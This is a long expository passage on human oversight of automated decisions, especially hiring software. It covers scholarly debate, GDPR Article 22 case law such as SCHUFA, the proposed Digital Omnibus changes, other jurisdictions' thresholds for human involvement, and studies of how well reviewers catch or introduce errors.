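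Huq points out that human and machine decisions are less distinct than they seem, because people design the software and produce the data it learns from. In Huq's view, a demand for a human decision therefore mostly concerns when a human takes part. A rejected applicant, for example, wants someone to consider her case after the software has scored it.

Huq examines four possible grounds for the right:

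- accuracy across the whole population
- the affected person's interest in taking part and receiving reasons
- the quality of the decision itself, such as whether it is reasoned and individual
- harmful effects on society beyond the person concerned

Huq concludes that none of the proposed grounds supports a general right to a human decision. Accuracy, for instance, favours whichever makes fewer mistakes, the person or the machine. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. The people who replaced it found far fewer. Human minds are also opaque, which weakens the argument that people should decide because software may not give reasons. A recruiter who cites "lack of experience", for example, may have been reacting to an accent.

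Huq takes the fear of automated decisions seriously. He retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only when one person investigated. A right to a human decision might have helped Taylor, but so might a right to an accurate background check.

Huq's alternative, a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court, is closer to the second of these. In statistics, software that gives applicants a 60% chance of doing a job well is calibrated if about 60% of them would do it well. Huq also intends the right to deal with due process, privacy and discrimination, so calibration in this narrow sense would not be enough. Suppose 100 men and 100 women all receive a score of 60%, and 50 of the men and 70 of the women would do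 the job well. The score is right for the whole group, since 120 out of 200 is 60%, but it overrates the men and underrates the women.

The right would let an applicant challenge the software even if a recruiter had approved the result. But the right would be hard to use in hiring, because an employer learns how well people work only if it hires them. To find out whether the software underrates rejected women, the employer would have to hire some of them anyway or find another measure of their ability. Even a well-calibrated system can be wrong about a particular woman, and this right alone would give her no claim.

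The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* interprets Huq as replacing the right to a human decision with a right to a better one, whether a human or a machine makes it. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees with Huq's case against the right to a human decision but not with the remedy. Adam-Prassl finds that the right in Article 22 of the GDPR has "failed on all counts", judged against aims from accuracy to dignity, and calls for other legal mechanisms that foster human agency. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the idea that flawed human decisions justify machine ones, because decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations.

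### What else a reviewer might be for

Both objections assume that reviewers are there mainly to improve decisions. Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles that a human in the loop might play, and one person often plays several. Applied to hiring, they might look like this:

| Role | Purpose | What a recruiter might do |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors and bias, and adapt to unusual circumstances | Raise a score that ignores relevant experience |
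| Resilience | Limit the damage when the system fails | Stop the software when it starts rejecting everyone |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Explain a rejection so that the applicant can answer it |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person affected | Read the CV so that a person has considered it |
| Accountability | Give someone responsibility | Sign the rejection and answer for it |
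| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about automation | Appear in the employer's AI policy |
| Friction | Slow the system down | Hold each day's rejections overnight |
| Warm body | Preserve a human job | Keep working as a recruiter |
| Interface | Connect people with the system | Enter details for an applicant who cannot use the website |

Evidence that recruiters correct scores badly counts against the first role, correcting errors, but has little bearing on most of the others. The roles also require different powers. A reviewer who corrects errors must be able to change the result. One who explains a decision must understand it but need not be able to change it, and one whom the employer keeps only to take the blame needs no power.

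Even in the corrective role, reviewers are sometimes better than nothing. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involvement. An audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% where a person had reviewed the case. The two groups of cases may have differed, so this is weak evidence of how much the reviewers helped. Green would also ask why the agency was using the system at all when reviewers still let through so many false accusations.

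This reply creates a problem for supporters of oversight, because an employer whose reviewer fails to catch errors can always say the reviewer was there to protect dignity or provide accountability. Crootof and colleagues therefore want legislators to state the reviewer's role in advance, or require designers to state it, so that others can check whether the reviewer fulfils it. They found the 2021 draft of the AI Act unclear about this role because its oversight duty seemed to mix correcting errors with protecting dignity.

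Crootof and colleagues also accept much of Green's criticism. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Legislators see that algorithms lack judgement and add a human to supply it, without considering how each will change the other's behaviour. The alternative is to regulate the human and the machine as one system. American railway rules, for example, require designers to give operators enough warning before they must act, to limit the number of colours on a display, and to record their assumptions about how people will perform, so that anyone can later compare these with experience. Such rules are expensive, and Crootof and colleagues concede that they may be harder to justify where mistakes do not kill people.

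### Planning for overseers who fail

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, shares these doubts about reviewers but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Because democracies do not assume that officials are wise and honest, they hold elections, divide powers and let courts overturn decisions. These checks are part of why people can trust the government. Laux wants to apply the same distrust to the people who oversee AI.

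Overseers can fail because they lack competence or because they have bad incentives, such as too little time or a wish to please a client. Laux proposes six principles to deal with this:

- **Justification:** the institution shows, preferably with tests, that its overseers can do the job.
- **Periodical mandates:** auditors rotate, so that they depend less on any one company.
- **Collective decisions:** several people decide, which makes one person's bias or corruption less harmful.
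- **Limited competence of institutions:** no single oversight body gains too much power.
- **Justiciability and accountability:** people can appeal, and careless overseers may face liability.
- **Transparency:** the public can see how oversight works and how well overseers perform.

These principles can conflict. An auditor who moves on every two years is harder to capture but has less time to learn how a system works. Laux notes that the AI Act requires two people to check biometric matches, which is too few to gain much from pooling judgements. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and judge independently, their majority will be right about 90% of the time. Two reviewers who disagree have no majority, and requiring both to confirm a match means rejecting more true matches than a single reviewer would.

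Laux's proposal answers Elish's worry about blame better than Green's worry about ability. Laux expects its principles to improve overseers' incentives but is less certain that they will improve competence, and relies heavily for that on testing overseers, an idea from Green. Laux also warns that such tests are easier to design for safety than for fairness, because people agree that an injury is bad but may disagree about which shortlist is fair. The principles are mainly for public bodies, though Laux thinks some could be useful in companies.

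### Fewer systems or fewer human decisions

Green and Huq would both object to a recruiter who confirms four hundred rejections without reading a CV, but they would propose different changes. In a hypothetical ministry's test of three ways to choose staff, recruiters working alone choose a good candidate 60% of the time, the software alone 75%, and recruiters who see the software's scores 70%.

The recruiters have chosen better with the software than they did alone, but not as well as the software would have by itself. Green requires evidence both that an algorithm improves human decisions and that people can oversee it. The ministry meets the first condition and arguably fails the second, so it might have to return to recruiters working alone, the least accurate method. Anyone who cares mainly about accuracy would remove the recruiters instead. Evidence that reviewers are bad at deciding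 when to override an algorithm therefore supports automation as much as it counts against it.

The two positions are closer where a decision needs little discretion. In Green's table, a trustworthy algorithm may decide such cases mostly or entirely alone, and Green accepts that too much human involvement could make the results worse. Much then depends on whether hiring mainly means predicting who will do the job well or also means balancing conflicting goals, such as experience and potential. In the second case, Green would keep humans in charge unless research showed that the algorithm helped them. Huq sees no general reason to presume in favour of a human.

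They also differ over who should make the final decision. Finding defective pipes is close to pure prediction, so Flint could probably have used its tool under Green's table. But Green would also give the public or its representatives the power to reject a system, and community pressure ended the tool's use in Flint. If people have a right to the better decision, as The Regulatory Review interprets Huq, a household whose defective pipe the city missed after it stopped using the tool would have good reason to complain.

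## How much human involvement the law requires

A rejected applicant's rights often depend on how much a person was involved in the decision. Many laws cover only decisions that software makes alone, so an employer may be able to avoid them by adding a recruiter. Suppose software rejects 400 applicants a day, and the law requires the employer to tell them about the automation, let them object and offer a human review. If the employer pays someone to click "confirm" on each rejection, and that click counts as human involvement, the applicants lose all three rights even though the same people are rejected.

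Legislators can define human involvement strictly, so that a recruiter's click to accept a software score does not count, or they can extend the law to decisions that software merely influences. A strict definition requires someone to find out what the recruiter actually did. The broader law makes that less important, but it covers many more decisions, including those where a competent person weighed the score against other evidence.

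### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 applies to a decision about a person that rests "solely on automated processing" and has legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR's recitals, which explain its provisions, give two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruiting without human intervention. An organisation may make such a decision in only three cases:

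- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards
- the person has explicitly consented

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The human review comes after the decision, and the reviewer may confirm it. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

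In guidelines they revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data, so a recruiter who sees only a score would not qualify.

Courts can disagree about whether a reviewer meets this standard. Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, and the drivers argued that software had made the decision. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's explanation that its staff had investigated and that two of them had to agree. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement was much more than a symbolic act, even though two people had apparently taken part in each decision.

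When a human is genuinely involved in the decision, the applicant loses the protection of Article 22. If a recruiter reads the CV carefully and still makes a mistake, the applicant cannot use that article to demand a review. Article 22 rests on the assumption that human decisions need less correction than automated ones, which is one of the points sceptics dispute.

### SCHUFA: a score as a decision

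Often one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this arrangement in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that predicts how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the resulting scores to lenders.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data it held on her and for the deletion of entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection authority took no further action against SCHUFA, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of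 Justice of the European Union.

If SCHUFA was right, it did not owe OQ the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions, because the lender had made the decision. But the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so it could not explain the score to her.

The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. The calculation was plainly automated. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score significantly affected the applicant. A narrower reading of "decision" would have left a gap in protection and made Article 22 easy to circumvent.

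The Court also held that Article 22, although worded as a right, prohibits such decisions in principle, so it protects people even if they do not invoke it. SCHUFA needed one of the three exceptions. The judges doubted whether the German statute on credit scoring was a valid authorisation, but left that question to the court in Wiesbaden.

The ruling makes a nominal reviewer less useful, because a score can be an automated decision even if a bank employee signs every refusal. Baum and Laux would place that employee in the loop, but they treat it as a separate question whether a score legally counts as a "decision".

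*SCHUFA* applies imperfectly to hiring. The credit agency calculated scores for its own business and was responsible for them under the GDPR. A company that supplies software that scores CVs often processes the data on the employer's behalf, in which case the employer would usually be responsible for both the score and the rejection. The applicant could still argue that the score was the real decision, but would make that argument against the employer.

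The Court did not say how much reliance "strongly" requires. Suppose recruiters at two employers follow the software's recommendation 95% of the time. At the first, they never open a CV. At the second, they read every CV before seeing the recommendation and usually reach the same conclusion. Only the first employer's recruiters rely on the recommendation. To tell the two cases apart, a court would need to know what the recruiters read, in what order and for how long.

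### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the person can learn

Whether a decision is automated also affects what the person affected can find out about it. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions covered by Article 22. The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025.

A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found the customer not creditworthy enough. An Austrian court held that the agency had not explained its assessment properly. When the customer tried to enforce that ruling, the city authorities in Vienna considered that the agency had already disclosed enough.

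The Court of Justice held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person could not use them to challenge the result. It might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the outcome. For example, an employer could tell an applicant that the software scored her at 52 and would have scored her at 68 without a two-year career break. She would then know what to contest, and might suspect indirect sex discrimination.

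Trade secrets do not automatically defeat this right. A company that claims one must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the competing interests in each case. National law cannot decide in advance that the company's secrets always come first.

If a recruiter really makes the decision, Article 15 does not clearly guarantee the same explanation of the software's score, even if the score had some influence. A recruiter's involvement can therefore make the software harder to investigate. The AI Act's right to an explanation partly fills this gap for high-risk systems, because it also covers decisions a person made with the system's help.

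### The proposed rewrite of Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The Commission's text would have replaced the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement that organisations may make such decisions "only where" one of the three existing exceptions applies. The Commission's wording appears, mixed with later changes, in the *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments.

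EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new wording departed from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Read literally, the two versions allow the same decisions, since "only where" still rules out all others. But judges might interpret a permission more generously than a right, and the new wording would make it easier to argue that automation is the normal case.

The Commission's second proposed change would have a clearer practical effect. The contract exception would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". Under the authorities' present guidelines, an organisation must consider whether a less intrusive method would work. An employer with tens of thousands of applicants may be able to show that it needs software to shortlist them. A shop with sixty applicants would find this difficult, because a manager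 could read all the CVs. Under the proposal, the manager's ability to do so would no longer count against the shop.

The Council's first compromise text, of February 2026, dropped the rewrite of Article 22, a change that EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) welcomed. In April, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the presidency, which chairs the Council's meetings, restored part of the rewrite but kept both the right and the prohibition. It left the GDPR's three exceptions unchanged and moved the point about contracts to a recital, which explains that a decision may be "necessary" even if it could also be made without software.

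The Council's draft of June 2026 kept that explanation and added that a human's ability to take the decision does not prevent an organisation from automating it. Recitals do not create rules on their own, but judges use them to interpret the articles. Employers could therefore gain much of what the Commission offered them, even though the article's wording would barely change.

Member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026, two weeks after a failed attempt (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The European Parliament must adopt its own position before the two sides can negotiate, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. In June, a draft by two of its committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions that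 an earlier draft had proposed (MLex, 2026, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*).

Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expected the Parliament to be ready in February 2027. That may be optimistic, because *Digital Omnibus*, an undated page by the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that the Parliament's negotiations have paused over disagreements within its largest group, the centre-right EPP. Until the two institutions agree, the original Article 22 remains in force.

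### Thresholds in other laws

Other legislators have set different thresholds for human involvement. The last column of this table covers a hypothetical case in which software scores every applicant and a recruiter approves each rejection without reading the CV.

| Law | Operative words | Does the law cover the rejection? |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | "based solely on automated processing" | Yes, under the authorities' guidelines |
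| UK: UK GDPR, Article 22A | "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision" | Yes |
| California: privacy regulations, section 7001 | "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking" | Yes |
| Colorado: law on automated decisions | "materially influence" | Yes, and perhaps even if the recruiter reads the CV |
| Brazil: data protection law, Article 20 | "solely" on the basis of automated processing (translated) | Depends on how strictly courts read "solely" |
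| New York City: Local Law 144 | "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" | Yes, if the score outweighs every other criterion |

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put the idea of meaningful human involvement into statute. Anyone assessing whether human involvement in a decision was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers may make regulations about what does and does not count as meaningful involvement. These provisions have applied since February 2026.

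The same Act weakened the protections against solely automated decisions. UK law used to prohibit such decisions outside the three exceptions, as EU law does. Now organisations may generally make them if they inform people, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data. An applicant in Britain has a clearer test than one in France for whether a decision is solely automated, but if it is, she usually gets safeguards afterwards instead of protection from the decision itself.

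California's regulations give the most concrete definition. A human reviewer counts only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who looks only at the score fails the second condition. The definition sets no minimum review time, although a recruiter who has four hours to review 400 CVs can spend only 36 seconds on each.

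An earlier draft of California's rules also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, for example by supplying a key factor. The state's privacy agency removed that phrase in 2025 before it adopted the rules. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. People will then gain rights to notice, to information and, with exceptions, to opt out. One exception allows an employer to refuse an opt-out if its hiring software works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

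Colorado's test is the system's influence on the decision. It can cover a conscientious recruiter who reads the CV but gives real weight to the system's score. An employer therefore can't avoid the law by adding a nominal reviewer, but the test creates disputes over how much influence is "material". An employer could say that its recruiters treat the score as background information, and an applicant would have trouble proving otherwise.

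A right to have an automated decision reviewed does not always include a right to a human reviewer, as Brazil's law shows. The data protection law of 2018 originally let people request review "by a natural person" of decisions based solely on automated processing. A presidential measure removed those words in December 2018, before the law took effect. Congress tried to restore human review in 2019, but President Bolsonaro vetoed the clause, arguing that it would make the business models of many companies, especially start-ups, unworkable and would reduce the supply of credit. Congress did not override the veto.

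Article 20 still entitles Brazilians to request a review, but the organisation may let another program carry it out. The organisation must provide clear information about its criteria, except where this would reveal trade secrets. If it withholds information for that reason, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination. An independent second program and an audit might be adequate for someone who mainly wants an accurate decision, but someone who wants a person to listen needs the human review that the deleted words required.

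### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated hiring tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet that threshold. Employers with a covered tool must have it independently audited for bias within the year before they use it, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

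The city's rules define that phrase narrowly. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. If a recruiter gives equal weight to the tool's score, an interview and a reference, the law does not cover the tool. Nobody else can easily check those weights, which the recruiter may never have written down.

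In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, a situation they called "null compliance". An employer with no posted audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its recruiters had enough discretion that no audit was needed, or might be ignoring the rules.

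In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city had received only two complaints about such tools in two years, and three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the right department.

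Some of these failures would have happened under any threshold. The city waited for complaints from people who mostly did not know that software had scored them, and the fine for a first violation is at most $500. The studies do not separate the effect of the definition from that of weak enforcement. But the definition made enforcement harder, because an inspector who finds no audit must still learn how the employer's recruiters weigh a score to tell whether the employer broke the law.

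A threshold based on the tool's function would be easier to check. If the law covered every tool that scores applicants, an inspector would only need to establish that the employer used one. Employers with careful recruiters would then have to pay for audits too. Covering these employers may be reasonable if the law requires them to test the software, but it would be harder to justify if the law bans them from using it.

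### What makes involvement real

The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) examines what people wrongly assume about human oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS, monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its document does not interpret the law, but it describes the practical conditions that a legal test has to capture. The mistaken assumptions include these:

- systems will operate only in the conditions their designers expected
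- systems will hand unusual cases to a person
- automation does not influence human judgement
- a decision is not automated if a person supervises the system
- reviewers have the authority to decide
- people and machines work better together

The first two concern cases that never reach a reviewer in time. A system may process a case despite high uncertainty unless its designers have built in a way to stop and alert someone. The EDPS suggests that software assessing welfare claims should pass a case to an official when, for example, a person's income records conflict with what they declared. CV software could do the same with a foreign qualification that it does not recognise. An employer that promises human review of "difficult cases" relies on the software to flag them, and without this function some may not reach a reviewer.

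Police in Durham, England, used a tool called HART to classify suspects as at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on whether to charge a suspect or offer a rehabilitation programme, but observers reported that the scores guided them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns that officers who defer to such scores can turn an advisory tool into an automated decision-maker.

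It therefore recommends a presumption of automation where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The organisation would treat the system as if it operated by itself and arrange effective oversight. This resembles the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, but the organisation would apply it beforehand as a precaution. If legislators adopted the presumption, the burden of proof would fall on an employer whose recruiters almost always followed the score, and not on the rejected applicant, to show whether the recruiters had exercised judgement.

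Reviewers may also not use the authority they formally have. A recruiter may fear the consequences of overriding a score that later turns out to be right, or feel unqualified to challenge it. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of them came out lower than teachers had predicted. An external advisory group was involved but had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Crick adds that reviewers need enough time to act on their own judgement, a condition that California's definition omits.

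The EDPS cites the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of people and machines working badly together. An automated system sometimes pushed the aircraft's nose down unexpectedly, and pilots with too little training and information struggled to override it. Two aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019. The pilots were highly skilled and had every reason to intervene, but skill and motivation were not enough without a system they could understand and control.

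The EDPS defines involvement as "meaningful" if it is active and improves the quality of the decisions, which is a stricter standard than in any of the laws above. A recruiter could have the information, authority and time to disagree, read every CV attentively, and still choose no better than the software. California would count that recruiter's involvement as human, but the EDPS would not count it as meaningful. The Californian approach is more practical for deciding which law applies, because an employer can find out in advance whether a recruiter has access to the CVs, but has to test the results to learn whether the recruiter improves them.

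### Monitoring instead of approving every decision

All these tests depend on whether a person made a real contribution to an individual decision. Baum and Laux instead read Article 14 of the AI Act as requiring a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and can intervene but does not approve each decision. Their reading suggests that such an overseer could protect applicants better than a recruiter who approves every decision.

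One reason is that a reviewer's attention is limited. Suppose the software rejects 400 applicants, 20 of them wrongly, and a recruiter has four hours to review the rejections. A recruiter who must approve all of them has 36 seconds for each and might catch a quarter of the errors, which is five. Now suppose the software sends out most rejections itself but holds back the 40 with the lowest confidence scores. The recruiter has six minutes for each. If this group contains 12 of the 20 errors and the recruiter catches three-quarters of them, nine wrongly rejected applicants benefit instead of five.

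But the figures depend on the software selecting the right 40. If its selection were no better than chance, the group would contain only about two errors, and the recruiter would catch one or two of them. The EDPS's warning that systems are often bad at detecting their own limits is therefore a serious objection. An employer would have to test whether the software's confidence reliably predicted its mistakes, and also check some of the rejections it made with high confidence.

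An overseer can also correct more than individual results. According to Baum and Laux, the overseer may intervene in the AI system, the screen that recruiters use, the recruiters' own conduct or the way the organisation arranges their work. An overseer who found that recruiters were approving rejections in three seconds could reduce their workload. One who noticed that the software penalised career breaks could block it from rejecting anyone for that reason. Baum and Laux call such advance limits *anticipatory* oversight, provided that the overseer can revise them based on experience.

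The overseer's independence also matters. Baum and Laux distinguish people who form their own judgement alongside a system from those whose judgement depends on what the system shows them. A recruiter who reads only the passages that the software has highlighted is in the second group, and may miss anything important that it did not highlight. A recruiter who had to both approve decisions and oversee the process would be checking their own approvals, so the employer would do better to give the two jobs to different people.

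Advance limits and later reviews do not reverse a particular rejection, so they do not help every applicant. In the example above, 360 people are rejected without anyone considering the decision, and eight of those rejections are wrong. Whether this is acceptable depends partly on whether oversight is meant to reduce errors or to ensure that someone considers each person's case.

Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply. An employer that replaced approvals with monitoring would be making those 360 decisions solely by automated means and would need a contract, a law or the applicants' consent to justify them. If it relied on a contract or consent, each of the 360 applicants could demand human intervention. They would not have that right under Article 22 if a recruiter had genuinely considered their CVs.

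## Whether reviewers catch a system's errors

Suppose hiring software decides 1,000 applications and gets 50 of them wrong. A recruiter reviews every decision, corrects 30% of the errors and wrongly overrides 4% of the 950 correct decisions. That removes 15 errors and adds 38, so the employer ends up with 73 wrong decisions instead of 50. Even a 4% rate of wrongful overrides adds more errors than the recruiter corrects, because the software made nineteen times as many correct decisions as wrong ones.

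Review reduces the number of errors only if it corrects more than it introduces:

*catch rate × error rate > wrongful-override rate × share of correct outputs*

In the example, the left side is 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015 and the right side is 0.04 × 0.95 = 0.038. To break even, the recruiter would have to catch 76% of the errors, or wrongly override no more than about 1.6% of the correct decisions.

The result also depends on how good the software is. This table keeps the same recruiter and changes only the software's error rate:

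| Errors per 1,000 decisions before review | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 40 | 47 |
| 50 | 15 | 38 | 73 |
| 200 | 60 | 32 | 172 |
| 600 | 180 | 16 | 436 |

This recruiter improves the results only when the software is wrong more than about 12% of the time. An equally careful recruiter would make the results worse if the software were wrong only 1% of the time. In the EU's airline passenger scheme, at least five out of every six of the software's matches were wrong, so officers were almost certain to improve on them.

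Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective. In *handover*, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In *error detection*, the person spots bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In *synergy*, the person and the system together do better than either would alone. A recruiter who makes hiring software's results worse on most days falls well short of synergy, but may still be worth having to take over when the software breaks down.

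The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but they often aren't. In the first example, review would still be worthwhile if each error the recruiter corrected was more than about two and a half times as harmful as each one the recruiter added. A police force might reasonably accept several missed suspects to avoid one wrongful arrest.

### Measuring catches and wrongful overrides

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, measured both rates for face recognition. They asked 801 untrained volunteers to compare pairs of photographs that four commercial algorithms had scored as similar. Each volunteer saw nine pairs of different people whom an algorithm would have matched, and three pairs of the same person. Most finished within ten minutes, or about 50 seconds a pair.

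At the strictest security setting, the volunteers caught about 80% of the false matches but confirmed only 67% of the true ones, so as reviewers they would have wrongly rejected a third of the true matches. At these rates, review reduces the total number of errors only if more than about 29% of the matches are false. The threshold would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers chose difficult pairs.

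The volunteers missed 8.5% of the false matches at the loosest setting and 21% at the strictest. A stricter algorithm makes fewer false matches, but the people it still confuses also look more alike to humans. Improving a system can therefore make review less useful, because fewer errors remain and they are harder to catch. The volunteers' miss rates also varied nearly twofold between algorithms of similar accuracy, so a police force that wants effective review should test its officers with the product it plans to buy.

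Under the AI Act, two people must confirm a biometric match. By these figures, two such reviewers judging independently would let through only about 4% of the false matches, but they would confirm only 45% of the true ones. The volunteers didn't know the algorithm's result, so automation bias could not affect them. An officer who knows that the software reported a match might catch fewer errors.

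In another test, *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted and with 10% of the correct outputs. If the experts had overridden every output they disagreed with, review would have helped only if the system was wrong nearly one time in five. They caught more of the false positives (51%) than of the false negatives (40%).

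An employer could measure these rates for its own recruiters. The "forced error" test that Spain's AI regulator recommends would show how many planted errors they catch. But the employer would also have to include correct outputs and count how many of those the recruiters changed, because otherwise a recruiter who overrode everything would get a perfect score.

### Comparing people and AI with AI alone

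Experiments on AI assistance often compare how well people do with AI and without it. That comparison is useful to an employer deciding whether to buy software. An oversight rule adds a person to software the employer already uses, so testing the rule requires comparing the person and software together with the software alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations. In tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as a recruiter does when accepting or rejecting an applicant, this shortfall was 0.27.

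The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, people and AI together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is also how many oversight rules work.

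One set of experiments shows the contrast clearly, because it used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds | 73% correct | 81% correct | 90% correct |

People added four more errors than they corrected for every 100 hotel reviews, but corrected 17 more than they added for every 100 birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This would explain the pattern, but the experiments did not test it directly.

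Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative, so the findings might have become outdated. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) therefore built *AutoAnalysis*, in which AI agents find and analyse new experiments on generative AI. Its October 2026 run covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations.

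That second figure comes from only 171 results, because most of the experiments did not test the AI alone. The agents may also have made mistakes in reading the papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. Even so, two largely separate sets of experiments, on different kinds of AI, both found that people with the final say generally do not improve on a system that is better at the task than they are.

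This average does not show whether a particular employer's recruiters help. Results varied widely between experiments, and the participants ranged from doctors to online crowdworkers, who benefited less from AI than others did. The experiments also measured task performance, so they provide little evidence about rare breakdowns or any other purpose a reviewer might serve.

### Following bad advice

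Experiments with planted errors show that reviewers can miss many of them. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes one in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

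Experience helped, but the experts still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The effect may differ in size in a hospital, because the experimenters invented the suggestions and made them wrong unusually often, and no patients could be harmed. In another experiment, the same bad advice misled doctors to a similar extent when it seemed to come from a human expert. Some of what lawyers call automation bias may therefore be a more general tendency to trust advice.

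Missing warnings can mislead people too. In a small study, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers detected a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. This is a problem for an employer whose recruiters look closely only at the CVs that software flags, because they may assume that the others are fine.

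Training does not reliably prevent this. In a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received some deliberately wrong advice reasoned less accurately than those who received none. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the effect. But an employer cannot assume that recruiters who have attended a course will not be misled by wrong advice.

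### Override rates in real offices

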